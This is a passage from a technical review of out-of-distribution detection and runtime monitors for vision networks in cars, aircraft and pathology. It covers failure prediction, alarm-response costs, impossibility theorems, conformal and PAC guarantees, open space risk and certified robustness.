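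This comparison is harsh on the operating-conditions monitor, which enforces agreed limits whether or not the network would have worked beyond them. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors to illustrate the framework, and better ones may exist. But they conclude that the system rejects too many good results for safety-critical use.

### Predicting a missed person

A monitor can also learn directly from a detector's failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one to predict when YOLOv8, a common object detector, has missed a person. Because the monitor evaluates the whole image, it can flag a missed person even though the detector drew no box around them.

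Zimmermann and colleagues ran YOLOv8 on about 64,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed any person in it. Their monitor converts YOLOv8's internal features into a vector of 64 numbers, and does the same with the features of DINO, a broadly trained foundation model. Training pushes the two vectors together for safe images and apart for unsafe ones. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when the angle between them is wide. They chose this design partly because two random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles, so an input unfamiliar to both networks should trigger the alarm by default.

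The monitor's threshold was set to reject 5% of safe images, and the test measured the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images the monitor accepted. The shifted images came from six domains: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather.

| Monitor | COCO photographs | Bad weather | Average of six shifted domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
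| Nearest-neighbour distance | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| Failure predictor | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the predictor removed more than half of the misses, while the OOD scores hardly helped. This agrees with Guérin and colleagues' argument, since people YOLOv8 misses in familiar scenes don't necessarily look novel. Part of the predictor's advantage comes from training on labelled failures, which the OOD methods did not use. A simpler monitor trained on the same labels, using only DINO's features, reached 69.1%.

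Most of the advantage disappeared on the shifted images. The predictor beat nearest-neighbour distance by 1.4 points on average but did worse on handmade objects and sketches. The paper's conclusion claims 85% on new visual domains too, which its results do not support. The measure also leaves out how many images the monitor rejects, so a monitor could score well by rejecting every crowded scene and accepting only easy pictures.

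### Failures outside the test set

These results support the main objection to judging monitors by known errors, which is that a monitor that catches them may still miss errors caused by a new kind of input. Engineers can't test a monitor on those errors in advance, because they can count a model's errors only on inputs that someone has collected and labelled.

In their second experiment, Dario and colleagues added noise to the landing images. The model-scope monitor caught about a fifth of the network's errors on the original images, but only 6% under heavy noise, when the network's error rate rose to 82%. The OOD monitor rejected every image with heavy noise. It also rejected practically all the images with light noise, even though the network was still correct on about 68% of them.

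The OOD monitor also misses errors, so neither monitor could have replaced the other. On images with a medium-strength blur that imitates frosted glass, the network got 39% wrong, and the OOD monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. The blur evidently left the four measured properties within their usual ranges.

Guérin and colleagues accept part of the objection, since they recommend including unfamiliar inputs when testing whether monitors catch errors. This is better than testing on familiar inputs alone, but it still leaves some failures untested. Novelty detection therefore still does something that error prediction can't. An OOD alarm means that the input is outside the range on which anyone measured the system's error rate. The model may still be right about that input, but its test results are no longer a reason to think so.

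### What the system does after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the system has a safer option. Zimmermann and colleagues name two: manoeuvring the vehicle into a low-risk state and calling a human operator. Hodge and colleagues argue that developers should decide before deployment how to respond immediately to each alert, how to assess it and how to correct its cause.

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on how often the alarm is right. Let p be the probability that the model is wrong when the alarm sounds, H the harm that the response then prevents, and C the cost of responding when the model was right. Responding pays if

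pH > (1 − p)C

In the landing test, the three monitors together rejected 31.1 correct results for every 9.7 errors. Acting on their alarms is therefore worthwhile only if an accepted error does more than 3.2 times as much harm as a needless rejection. For the model-scope monitor alone, the threshold is 1.65. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two catches 2.3 more errors per 100 images but rejects 10.8 more correct results, so its threshold is 4.7. A missed runway could easily be that much worse than a discarded image, but a designer should calculate the threshold for each monitor as well as for the set.

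The ratio is also a reason to match the response to the strength of the alarm. A car can slow down slightly on weak evidence because this does little harm, but hard braking needs stronger evidence because it can cause a collision. Processing time also matters, since LARAD takes 0.073 seconds per frame on a desktop graphics card, during which a car at 45 mph travels about 1.5 metres.

Checking another sensor is often less disruptive than changing course. Lidar can confirm that a strange patch on the road has height, and an aircraft's navigation system can confirm where the runway should be. The check helps only if the second source doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Dario and colleagues note that vision tasks often have no simple alternative to a neural network, so the backup may be another network with similar weaknesses.

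Handing over to a person works best when that person has time to respond. A pathologist can look at a referred slide later, but a car's operator may have only seconds, as in the Tempe crash. In an aircraft, one rejected image may hardly matter if the next is accepted, but images of the same runway resemble each other, so a monitor that rejects one may reject them throughout the approach. The crew would then lose the system on the landing it was least prepared for. Frequent false alarms also wear down the people who must respond to them. Zimmermann and colleagues give this alarm fatigue as a reason to ignore harmless novelty and alert people only when the detector is likely to have missed someone.

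## Is it proved that no detector works for every unknown?

No test can cover every unknown input, and several theorems show that no detector can work on all of them. The theorems differ in their assumptions and definitions of success, but a small example illustrates most of the argument.

### A thousand cells

In a simple example, the space of possible inputs is divided into 1,000 cells of equal size. Known inputs occupy 500 cells, in any arrangement, and unknown inputs occupy the other 500. The detector was trained on 100 of the known cells. Of the 900 cells not used in training, 400 contain known inputs and 500 contain unknown inputs.

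About 10²⁶⁷ patterns fit this training data, and any given unseen cell is known in four-ninths of them. Averaged over these patterns, a rule that accepts 450 of the unseen cells therefore accepts 200 of the 400 known ones and 250 of the 500 unknown ones, which is half of each. In general, a rule that accepts m unseen cells accepts an average share of m/900 of both groups, which is no better than chance.

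A cleverer rule does no better on average over all the patterns, because its gains on some exactly cancel its losses on others. For example, accepting the neighbours of the seen cells works well if known cells clump together, but it does worse than chance if the pattern is a chessboard, with an unknown cell on every side of each known one.

The detector can still recognise the 100 cells it has seen, which raises its average AUROC over all 1,000 cells to 0.6. This gain comes only from memorising those cells, and it approaches zero when cells far outnumber training examples, as they do with photographs.

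The result changes if we assume that the cells form a row and the known ones are all next to each other. The detector can then accept everything from the leftmost to the rightmost cell in its training data. This range covers about 492 of the 500 known cells on average and no unknown ones, with no more training data than before.

### The best possible test

If designers knew the true distribution of unknown inputs, they could use it in place of the background model in a likelihood ratio. Let p be the density of the known inputs and q the density of the unknown ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, no novelty score detects more unknown inputs at the same false-alarm rate than

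A(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Flagging a region of inputs raises the false-alarm rate by the probability that known inputs fall there, and raises the detection rate by the probability that unknown inputs do. With a fixed limit on false alarms, a detector should therefore start with the regions where unknown inputs are most probable relative to known ones.

Training supplies samples from p and nothing about q. The table shows three regions of feature space and two possible distributions of unknown inputs.

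| Region | Known | Unknown, case 1 | Unknown, case 2 | Ratio, case 1 | Ratio, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.5 |

When false alarms are limited to 10%, a density threshold flags region C, where known inputs are rarest. It catches 60% of the unknown inputs in case 1 but only 5% in case 2, which is worse than flagging inputs at random. The best rule for case 2 flags inputs in region A one time in six, but nothing in the training data would lead a designer to choose it.

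Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the likelihood ratio is therefore a principled method, not merely a fix for density models. That holds only if the designer has grounds for choosing q.

Li and colleagues found that a density model that fits the known inputs better can be a worse detector. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, showed that even the exact density can detect unknown inputs less well than a poor estimate of it. They took a trained Glow model, treated the images it generates as the known inputs, and trained a second, smaller Glow on 40,000 of them. The second model fitted these images worse than the true model did (3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45), but it was better at distinguishing them from celebrity portraits (AUROC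 of 0.98 compared with 0.96). The second model's errors happened to lower the density of the portraits more than that of the known images.

### An undetectable unknown for every score

Zhang and colleagues also prove that every novelty score fails on some distribution of unknown inputs, even if the score makes use of the exact density p. Their theorem requires only that different inputs can share the same score, which is practically unavoidable when a score reduces a whole image to one number. For any such score A, there is a distribution Q, different from the known distribution P, for which

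Pr_Q(A(x) > τ) = Pr_P(A(x) > τ) for every threshold τ

The detection rate then equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5.

To construct Q, they group the inputs by score. Within a group, they make some inputs rarer and the others more common, keeping the group's total probability unchanged. This changes the distribution of the inputs but not of their scores.

Their illustration uses a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, where the density depends only on the distance from the centre. Q takes each point whose two coordinates have opposite signs and flips the sign of the second, so that (3, −4) becomes (3, 4). Both points are 5 from the centre, so they have the same density. Half of the plane is now empty, but no threshold on the density can reveal this. A typicality test also fails, because it uses only the density.

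The theorem shows that every score has unknowns it cannot detect, but another score may detect them. A score that checks whether the two coordinates have the same sign would reach an AUROC of 0.75 against this Q, though it would fail against other distributions. Designers can combine several scores, but the combination is itself a score, so it also has unknowns it cannot detect.

Many of these undetectable unknowns would also be harmless. Q consists of points that P could have produced, but in different proportions. If a car encounters only vans for an hour, its inputs come from an unusual distribution, but each van is familiar, and there is no reason for a detector that examines one image at a time to flag any of them. The proof therefore has little bearing on objects that could never have appeared among the known inputs.

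Zhang and colleagues think that most of the image collections in these tests are of that second kind. Nobody would expect to draw an image of a house number from a distribution of animals and vehicles, even with unlimited samples. If they are right, the true density p is zero at every house-number image and positive at every known image, so a threshold on the exact density would separate them perfectly. A change of coordinates wouldn't alter this, because it can reorder positive densities but can't make a zero density positive. They acknowledge that their assumption can't be tested.

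On this view, density models fail on house numbers because their estimates are wrong, and a very small error is enough to cause the failure. Suppose there are 1,000,000 equally likely known images and 10,000 unknown ones. A model that moves 1% of the probability from the known images to the unknown ones, spread evenly, gives each unknown image a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each known image slightly less, 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so it ranks every unknown image as more familiar than every known one. Yet the average −log p(x) on known images rises only from 13.816 to 13.826, and 99% of the images the model generates are still known ones.

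In a further experiment, PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, was trained on pictures of clothes and also trained to assign low density to handwritten digits. The AUROC for distinguishing clothes from digits rose from 0.10 to 1.00, and the model fitted the clothes only slightly worse. This shows that such a model can represent a suitable density, but the unknowns had to be specified in advance for the training.

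### What a learning method would have to achieve

Real detectors learn from a finite sample and do not know p. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when more data would eventually be enough. If a share α of the inputs in operation is unknown, the risk of a rule h is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_known(h) + α R_unknown(h)

R_known is the error rate on known inputs, including assignments to the wrong class, and R_unknown is the share of unknown inputs that the rule accepts. The learning method uses n known examples to select a rule from a fixed collection H, called the hypothesis class. For example, H could contain all the rules that a network of a given size can express. Detection is learnable if the method's expected risk exceeds that of the best rule in H by at most ε(n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) must hold for every pair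 of known and unknown distributions under consideration.

They find a condition that any learnable case must satisfy. For each pair of distributions and every α,

min R_α(h) = (1 − α) min R_known(h) + α min R_unknown(h)

where each minimum is over the rules in H (strictly, it is an infimum). The left side is the lowest risk that one rule can achieve. The right side lets one rule handle the known inputs and another handle the unknown ones. The two sides are equal only if a single rule can do both jobs as well as two separate rules could. The condition is necessary because the training data look the same whatever α is, so the method must choose a rule that is nearly best for every α.

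The condition fails when known and unknown inputs overlap. Suppose that 20% of known inputs and 30% of unknown ones fall in a shared region and the rest are easy to separate. Rejecting everything in the region gives an expected loss of 0.2(1 − α), and accepting it gives 0.3α. At α = 0.5, the left side of the condition is therefore 0.10 and the right side is 0. Rejection is better when α is above 0.4 and acceptance is better when it is below, but the training data do not contain α.

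The 2024 paper extends an earlier conference version by proving similar results for AUROC, which does not depend on α. For AUROC, the obstacle is that the data do not show which unknowns will appear. In the table of three regions, the best ranking for case 1 has an AUROC of 0.825 in that case but only 0.355 in case 2, where the best possible is 0.655. No ranking is best for both cases. Fang and colleagues show that if all distributions are allowed, detection is not learnable for any nontrivial hypothesis class.

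Even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable, depending on the hypothesis class. A standard measure of a class's size is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. In ordinary classification, if the VC dimension is finite, enough data will lead to a nearly best rule. Fang and colleagues prove that detection, by contrast, is not learnable over all non-overlapping pairs if the class has a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input, and contains rules that accept infinitely many inputs.

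Such a hypothesis class is too small to express every pattern that the known inputs might form. When there are finitely many possible inputs and one known class, the hypothesis class must contain every possible rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. For the 1,000 cells, that is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules.

For fully connected networks, including those that use softmax confidence or energy as the score, detection of non-overlapping unknowns is learnable with some architecture if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. In the cell example, a detector could memorise the known cells, and about 1,500 random draws would leave fewer than 5% of them unseen. But the guarantee is of no practical use for photographs, because nobody can memorise a comparable share of all possible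 photographs or build a network large enough to express every pattern among them.

Fang and colleagues also find more useful cases in which detection can be learned. In one, known and unknown inputs together cover a fixed region, and the density of an even mixture of the two stays between set limits. Any part of the region without known inputs must then contain unknown ones, so the absence of known examples is evidence that an input there is unknown. The upper limit also prevents unknown inputs from being concentrated in a space too small to notice. Under these conditions, detection is learnable if the hypothesis class contains a perfect rule and is not too large.

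### A gap too narrow to see

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement that a single limit on the error hold for every pair of distributions. They call detection uniformly learnable if a designer can say in advance how many examples will be enough, whatever the distributions are. They call it non-uniformly learnable if the method always stops eventually with a good rule, but the number of examples it needs depends on the distributions and has no fixed limit.

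They first prove a "no free lunch" theorem for the uniform case, with an argument close to the cell example. Take 3N points, of which 2N are known and N are unknown, and let training show N of the known ones. The N known points still unseen carry half of the known probability, and the N unknown points carry all of the unknown probability. If every division of the points is possible, nothing distinguishes the two groups. Rejecting all the unseen points costs (1 − α)/2, accepting them all costs α, and any mixture costs something in between. No method can therefore guarantee a risk below

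min{α, (1 − α)/2}

When fewer than a third of inputs are unknown, this minimum is α, the risk of accepting every input. Without further assumptions, therefore, no method can guarantee a lower overall risk than using no detector. The theorem applies if arbitrarily large sets of points can be divided in every possible way and the probability can be distributed freely within each group.

Non-uniform learning sets no limit on the number of examples a method can use, but it still fails if the only assumption is that known and unknown inputs do not overlap. The proof starts with known inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any method must stop after some number of examples, say 10,000. The proof then changes the distribution slightly by removing the known inputs from a gap one ten-millionth wide, moving their probability elsewhere, and placing all the unknown inputs at a single point y inside the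 gap.

The chance that any of the 10,000 examples would have landed in the gap is at most 0.1%. The method will therefore nearly always choose the same rule with the gap as without it. Let λ be the risk that the method guarantees. When there is a gap at y, accepting y costs α, so the method can accept y with a probability of at most about λ/α. The gap could be anywhere, so this limit holds for every point between 0 and 1. But then, when there is no gap, the method must reject at least a share 1 − λ/α of the known inputs. This costs (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), which must not exceed λ either, so

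λ ≥ α(1 − α)

If 1% of inputs are unknown, the lowest error rate that any method can guarantee is 0.99%, and accepting every input already achieves 1%. More examples don't help, because for any number of examples there is a gap narrow enough that this limit still holds. Garov and Chaudhuri place no restriction on the rules that the method may choose, so the failure isn't caused by too small a hypothesis class. They use the same construction to disprove a conjecture about when detection is learnable, from Fang and colleagues' conference paper.

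### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri then add assumptions and ask which method each one permits. Their general procedure considers every pair of distributions consistent with the assumptions and the training examples. It accepts an input only if the input cannot be unknown under any of these pairs. In the 1,000-cell example, with no assumption about the pattern, the procedure accepts only the 100 cells seen in training. If we assume that the known cells form an unbroken row, it also accepts every cell between the first and last of those 100.

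The table gives their results. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. "Bounded" means the known inputs lie within a region of known size.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| They are at least a given distance apart | Yes, with the general procedure | Yes, if bounded |
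| No overlap, and the density of one group is smooth | Yes, with a variant of the procedure | Yes, if bounded |
| No overlap, and the known region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex known region and a known distribution with a density | Yes, with the general procedure | No, even if bounded |

If every unknown input is more than a distance t from every known one, the detector can accept anything within t of a training example. This rule uses a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and never accepts an unknown input. Its false alarms decline as the training examples fill the known region. Fang and colleagues also note that Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method is consistent in this setting, meaning that its risk approaches the best possible as the amount of data grows.

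The proof also gives a sufficient number of examples. It covers the known region with small cubes and requires an example in nearly every cube that matters. In two dimensions, with a known region ten times as wide as t, about 155,000 examples are enough to keep false alarms below 5% with 95% probability. In ten dimensions the proof needs up to 10¹⁸ cubes, and for the 768 features of a ViT-B network it needs up to about 10²¹⁰⁷. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice, because real features probably occupy only a small part of that space, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

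The designer must also know t, which in feature space means knowing how close an unseen class can come to the known ones. That is the original question in another form. Li and colleagues' network mapped dogs to the same region as cats, so no useful distance separated the two.

Smoothness works because it rules out the narrow gap. A smooth (Hölder continuous) density cannot change faster than a set rate. If the density of unknown inputs is zero at a known point and can rise by at most 2 per unit of distance, then in one dimension at most 2% of unknown inputs can lie within 0.1 of that point. The detector can therefore accept a small neighbourhood around each example at little risk. If the known density is the smooth one, the detector should instead accept regions where the examples are dense, because the known density must fall to zero before any unknown inputs begin.

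This covers some near unknowns, a case Fang and colleagues describe as an open question for theory. Designers must still specify in advance how fast the density can change, and they cannot check that assumption for objects they have never seen.

If the known region is convex, the detector can accept everything between its training examples, as it does with the row of cells. In two dimensions this can fail, because nearly all the known inputs may lie on the edge of a circle, and a polygon with its corners on that edge touches it only at the corners, however many there are. If the known distribution has a density, none of its probability lies exactly on the edge, so the method eventually works. But the inputs may still lie so close to the edge that nobody can say in advance how many examples the method will need.

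### What the theorems leave open

These worst-case results show that each detector fails for some distributions, but they don't show that those distributions occur on roads or in hospitals. A high AUROC on a benchmark doesn't contradict them, because it measures performance only on the unknowns in that benchmark.

The cell example averages over patterns instead of taking the worst one, but it treats all 10²⁶⁷ patterns as equally likely, and nearly all of them look like static. Real objects have more structure. Two photographs of bicycles have much in common, and small changes to an image rarely turn a bicycle into something else. A detector that relies on such regularities can do far better than chance while they hold. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may succeed for this reason, and they expect an average-case theory to give more positive results. In an open world, such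 a theory would have to assume a distribution over possible unknowns.

Some of the unknown inputs in the proofs are contrived, such as a single point in a gap one ten-millionth wide. But particular detectors can fail just as badly on ordinary images. Glow failed on house numbers, and a network can fail on angry faces if its training task ignores expressions. Any detector's worst cases may therefore include ordinary objects, and these cases may become common if someone searches for inputs that the detector accepts.

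The proofs also assume that the detector learns only from known inputs and judges each new input separately. Training on example outliers relaxes the first assumption, and judging inputs in batches relaxes the second. In the two-dimensional example, the two coordinates of every point from Q have the same sign. In a batch of ten known points, all ten would show this pattern only about once in a thousand batches. But the detector has to check the signs, because the densities of ten points from Q would still look normal.

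A designer can control false alarms despite these results, because the false-alarm rate depends only on the known inputs, which the designer can sample. Some procedures guarantee a limit on this rate. Missed detections, however, depend on q, so any guarantee about them needs an assumption about the unknown inputs.

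## What can be guaranteed, and under which assumptions?

The impossibility theorems rule out a detector that works on every unknown, but narrower guarantees are still possible. Each makes a claim, such as "at most 1% of known images will raise an alarm", that is guaranteed only if an assumption about the inputs holds in operation.

### A limit on false alarms

Conformal p-values turn any novelty score into a limit on false alarms. The designer sets aside a calibration set of n known images that played no part in training and computes their scores. The p-value of a new image x is then

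p(x) = (1 + number of calibration images that score at least A(x)) / (n + 1)

Suppose nine of 999 calibration images look at least as unusual as the new one. The new image's p-value is then (1 + 9)/1,000 = 0.01. A detector that flags every image with a p-value of 0.01 or less will flag at most 1% of known images on average.

The proof is a counting argument. If the new image is known, it is one of 1,000 similar images and equally likely to hold any rank from most to least unusual, so its chance of being among the ten most unusual is 10 in 1,000. This holds for any network and any score, however bad. Most benchmarks accept 95% of known inputs, which is nearly the same procedure, but the conformal version is exact for a finite calibration set.

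The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how far the rate for a single set can differ from that average. With 999 calibration images and a target of 1%, the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 990. The mean is 1%, but about 7% of calibration sets give a rate above 1.5%. Even with 1,600 images, a rate that high is still quite possible.

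Bates and colleagues therefore adjust the p-values so that the limit holds for the engineer's own calibration set with a chosen probability, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration images, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. An image must then look more unusual to be flagged, so the detector misses more unknowns.

Very low false-alarm rates also require large calibration sets, because a p-value computed from n calibration images cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). For the car camera considered earlier, one false alarm an hour means flagging only one known frame in 36,000, which requires at least 35,999 calibration images.

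### A limit on the share of alarms that are false

A laboratory that checks slides in batches may care more about what share of the flagged slides are ordinary. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share. It sorts the m p-values in a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags those k inputs. With 1,000 slides and α = 10%, it flags 20 slides if the twentieth smallest p-value is at most 0.002 and no larger k meets the condition. On average, at most 10% of the flagged slides will be ordinary.

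The p-values in a batch are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg limit still holds, on average over calibration sets, if the known slides are independent of one another. But the dependence invalidates Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values into one test of whether a batch contains any unknowns. When the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a Fisher test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one 20.5% of the time. Bates and colleagues provide a correction for this test.

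### When known images are not exchangeable

The counting argument assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds for independent draws from one distribution but not for consecutive video frames.

Suppose an engineer calibrates on 999 consecutive frames at 10 frames a second, which is about 100 seconds of one street. When the car turns into another street, every frame may look more unusual than all 999, and the detector may raise an alarm continuously. Taking one random frame from each of 999 separate drives would be better. The limit then holds for a random frame from a new drive, provided that the drives are exchangeable. Alarms will still cluster.

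Changing weather breaks exchangeability too. If the calibration images were taken in summer and fog makes familiar streets score higher, the p-values of foggy images will be too small and the false alarm rate will exceed the limit. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) measured excess false alarms in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. Thresholds calibrated on training data to flag 10% of known inputs flagged 19.4% of known test inputs on average.

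*ConfHit* (2026) cites extensions of conformal p-values to covariate shift. These give more weight to calibration images that are more typical of the new conditions. The designer must know or estimate how much more likely each image has become under those conditions, which is difficult for weather the fleet has never recorded.

Even when exchangeability holds, conformal p-values do not limit missed detections. A detector that gives each image a random novelty score meets a 1% limit on false alarms, but it catches only 1% of unknown inputs. A well-designed score also catches only 1% if the network gives unknown inputs the same features as known ones.

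### A limit on missed detections

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, limit missed detections using a second, unlabelled collection that contains some unknowns. One of their examples is a stream survey like Dietterich's. Scientists have a clean set of identified insects from the known taxa and a fresh catch that includes other species. They can estimate from experience the share α of the catch that belongs to those other species, but they don't know which specimens those are.

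For a threshold τ, let F₀ be the share of clean inputs that score below it, Fₘ the share of the mixture, and Fₐ the share of unknown inputs, which is the missed-detection rate. Because the mixture consists of known and unknown inputs,

Fₘ = (1 − α) F₀ + α Fₐ

and therefore

Fₐ = (Fₘ − (1 − α) F₀) / α

Suppose that 10% of the catch is unknown, and that 95% of clean insects and 86.5% of the catch fall below the threshold. The share of unknown insects that the detector misses is then (0.865 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1 = 0.10, or 10%, which the scientists can calculate without identifying any of them. Liu and colleagues' algorithm chooses the highest threshold that keeps the estimated missed share within the target, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

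The division by α makes the estimate fragile. If Fₘ is wrong by half a percentage point, the missed share is wrong by 5 points when α is 10%, and by 50 points when α is 1%. The number of examples needed therefore rises steeply as unknowns become rarer. Liu and colleagues prove that the missed share exceeds its target by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the clean and mixed sets each contain more than

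n = ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

examples. The table gives n for δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05.

| Share of unknowns in the mixture | Examples needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 350 billion |

The last row matches the rate of unknown frames assumed earlier for a car. Collecting 350 billion frames at 10 frames a second would take nearly 10 million hours of driving, even if consecutive frames counted as independent examples.

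The formula overestimates how many examples are needed. Liu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with a target of catching 95% of unknowns. With 10,000 examples in each set, it caught 95.1% on average when α was 10%, but only 91.8% when α was 1%.

The scientists must also know α, or an upper limit on it. If they estimate it at 9% in the example above when it is really 10%, the formula gives a missed share of 0.6% instead of 10%, and they will set the threshold too high. If they estimate it at 20%, the formula gives 52.5%, and they will lower the threshold much further than they need to. Overestimating α causes false alarms, but Liu and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if known inputs tend to score lower than the mixture. They had not found a method that guarantees an upper limit on α from the data.

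The guarantee can still hold when the novelty score is poor, but the detector then raises more false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested this on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with 200 classes treated as known, 800 as unknown, and softmax confidence as the score. With 10% unknowns, 10,000 examples and a target of 95%, the detector caught 90.2% of the unknowns and flagged 62% of the known images. In 1,000 images, that would be about 90 correct alarms and 558 false ones.

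This guarantee avoids the impossibility theorems because they assume that no sample of the unknowns is available, and the mixture provides one. It applies only if future unknowns come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, although their share of the data may change. If a species from another continent invades the stream next year, the detector could miss every specimen without contradicting the theorem. Liu and colleagues add that such a guarantee makes no sense when an adversary chooses the unknowns.

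### A limit on distance from the training data

Geometric guarantees don't require a sample of unknowns. They limit how far from the training data a system can accept an input. Scheirer and colleagues called the region far from all training examples "open space", and Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, restate their definition. Open space is everything within a large ball S that lies more than a distance r from every training example. If f(x) is positive where the system recognises a class and zero elsewhere, the open space risk is

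R = ∫ f(x) dx over open space / ∫ f(x) dx over S

This is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space.

Suppose there is a single feature, the training examples fill the range from 0 to 10, r is 1 and S runs from −100 to 100. A rule that accepts everything between −1 and 11 has an open space risk of zero. A rule that accepts everything above −1, as a simple linear classifier might, accepts a length of 101. The 89 units above 11 are open space, so the risk is 89/101, or about 0.88.

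Bendale and Boult prove that setting a high enough threshold on the recognition score can reduce the risk to any desired level, including zero, if the score is a sum of terms that each fall off suitably with distance from the training data. The result also holds when a linear transformation produces the features, although a small remaining risk can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions the transformation removes.

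A nearest-neighbour detector that accepts only inputs within r of a training example meets the condition directly, because it accepts no open space. Sun and colleagues rescale the feature vectors to length 1, which weakens this guarantee because the detector then ignores their original lengths. Detectors that use energy or the maximum logit can fail the condition altogether, since doubling an input's features can make it score as more familiar. Bendale and Boult warn that thresholding the output of a convolutional network does not control open space risk.

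Keeping open space risk low can cause many false alarms. If the known inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, two of them are typically about 14 apart. With the radius r set to 5, a zero-risk rule would therefore reject practically every new known input. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that a threshold with no open space risk may leave little or no ability to generalise.

Open space risk also measures volume, not how often unknown inputs occur there. A rule with zero open space risk still accepts every unknown input whose features lie within r of a training example, such as Li and colleagues' dogs. The theorem about linear transformations does not extend to deep networks, which are nonlinear, so limiting distance in feature space does not limit how strange an accepted image can be.

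The geometric guarantee limits missed detections only if unknown inputs are far enough from known ones. Garov and Chaudhuri expect this to hold when unknown inputs differ from known ones in meaning or style, or in the features of a suitably trained network. But whether a network is suitably trained depends on which unknown inputs it will receive.

### Resistance to deliberate evasion

The limits on missed detections so far assume that nobody is trying to defeat the detector. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an unknown image can make most detectors accept it. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) found that detectors which caught close to 85% of ordinary unknown images missed up to 99.8% of deliberately altered ones.

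For an unknown image x, certified detection proves an upper limit on the classifier's confidence for every image that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel value. The proof covers only these changes. If the limit is 0.4 and the system rejects images with confidence below 0.6, no change within ε can get the image accepted.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, compute the limit with interval bound propagation. The method replaces each pixel value with a range and works out the resulting range of every number in the network, layer by layer. Suppose a unit doubles one pixel value and subtracts another, and the two values are 0.5 and 0.3. The unit's output is 0.7. If each pixel value can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, the output ranges from 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 to 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. The next layer takes this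 range as its input.

The resulting limit is always safe but often too cautious, because the method does not track how the numbers are related. If the next layer subtracted the unit's output from an identical copy, the true answer would always be 0, but the method would give a range from −0.6 to 0.6. This excess accumulates over many layers. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the upper limit low around example outliers. They also report useful limits on other collections of unknown images, without much loss of accuracy. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) reports certified limits, high accuracy, and ordinary detection performance similar to that of outlier exposure.

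Certified methods may resist evasion less well in practice than methods without a proof. According to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), they performed worse than adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images, when alterations were the usual test size of ε = 8/255, or about 3% of the pixel range. Adversarial training offers no proof that some other alteration won't succeed, so a designer had to choose between modest protection that was proven and stronger measured protection that a new attack might reduce.

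A certificate also covers very little of the open world. It applies only to one image and images very close to it, so it does not cover the same object seen from another angle or partly hidden. Engineers can compute certificates for test images they already know show unknown objects, but not for an object that nobody has photographed. If the detector accepts the unaltered image as known, no certificate can be issued for it. A limit on confidence around unknown images also does not stop someone from making a known object look unfamiliar to the detector.

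### Detectors that learn in operation

Since known inputs drift over time, a fixed detector gradually goes out of date. In the open-world systems that Bendale and Boult describe, people label the flagged inputs, and the systems then learn them as new classes. Adaptive detectors are designed to update without these labels. Some store the inputs that look most familiar as further examples of known inputs. Others store the inputs that look most unusual as examples of unknown inputs, and compare new inputs with both known and unknown examples.

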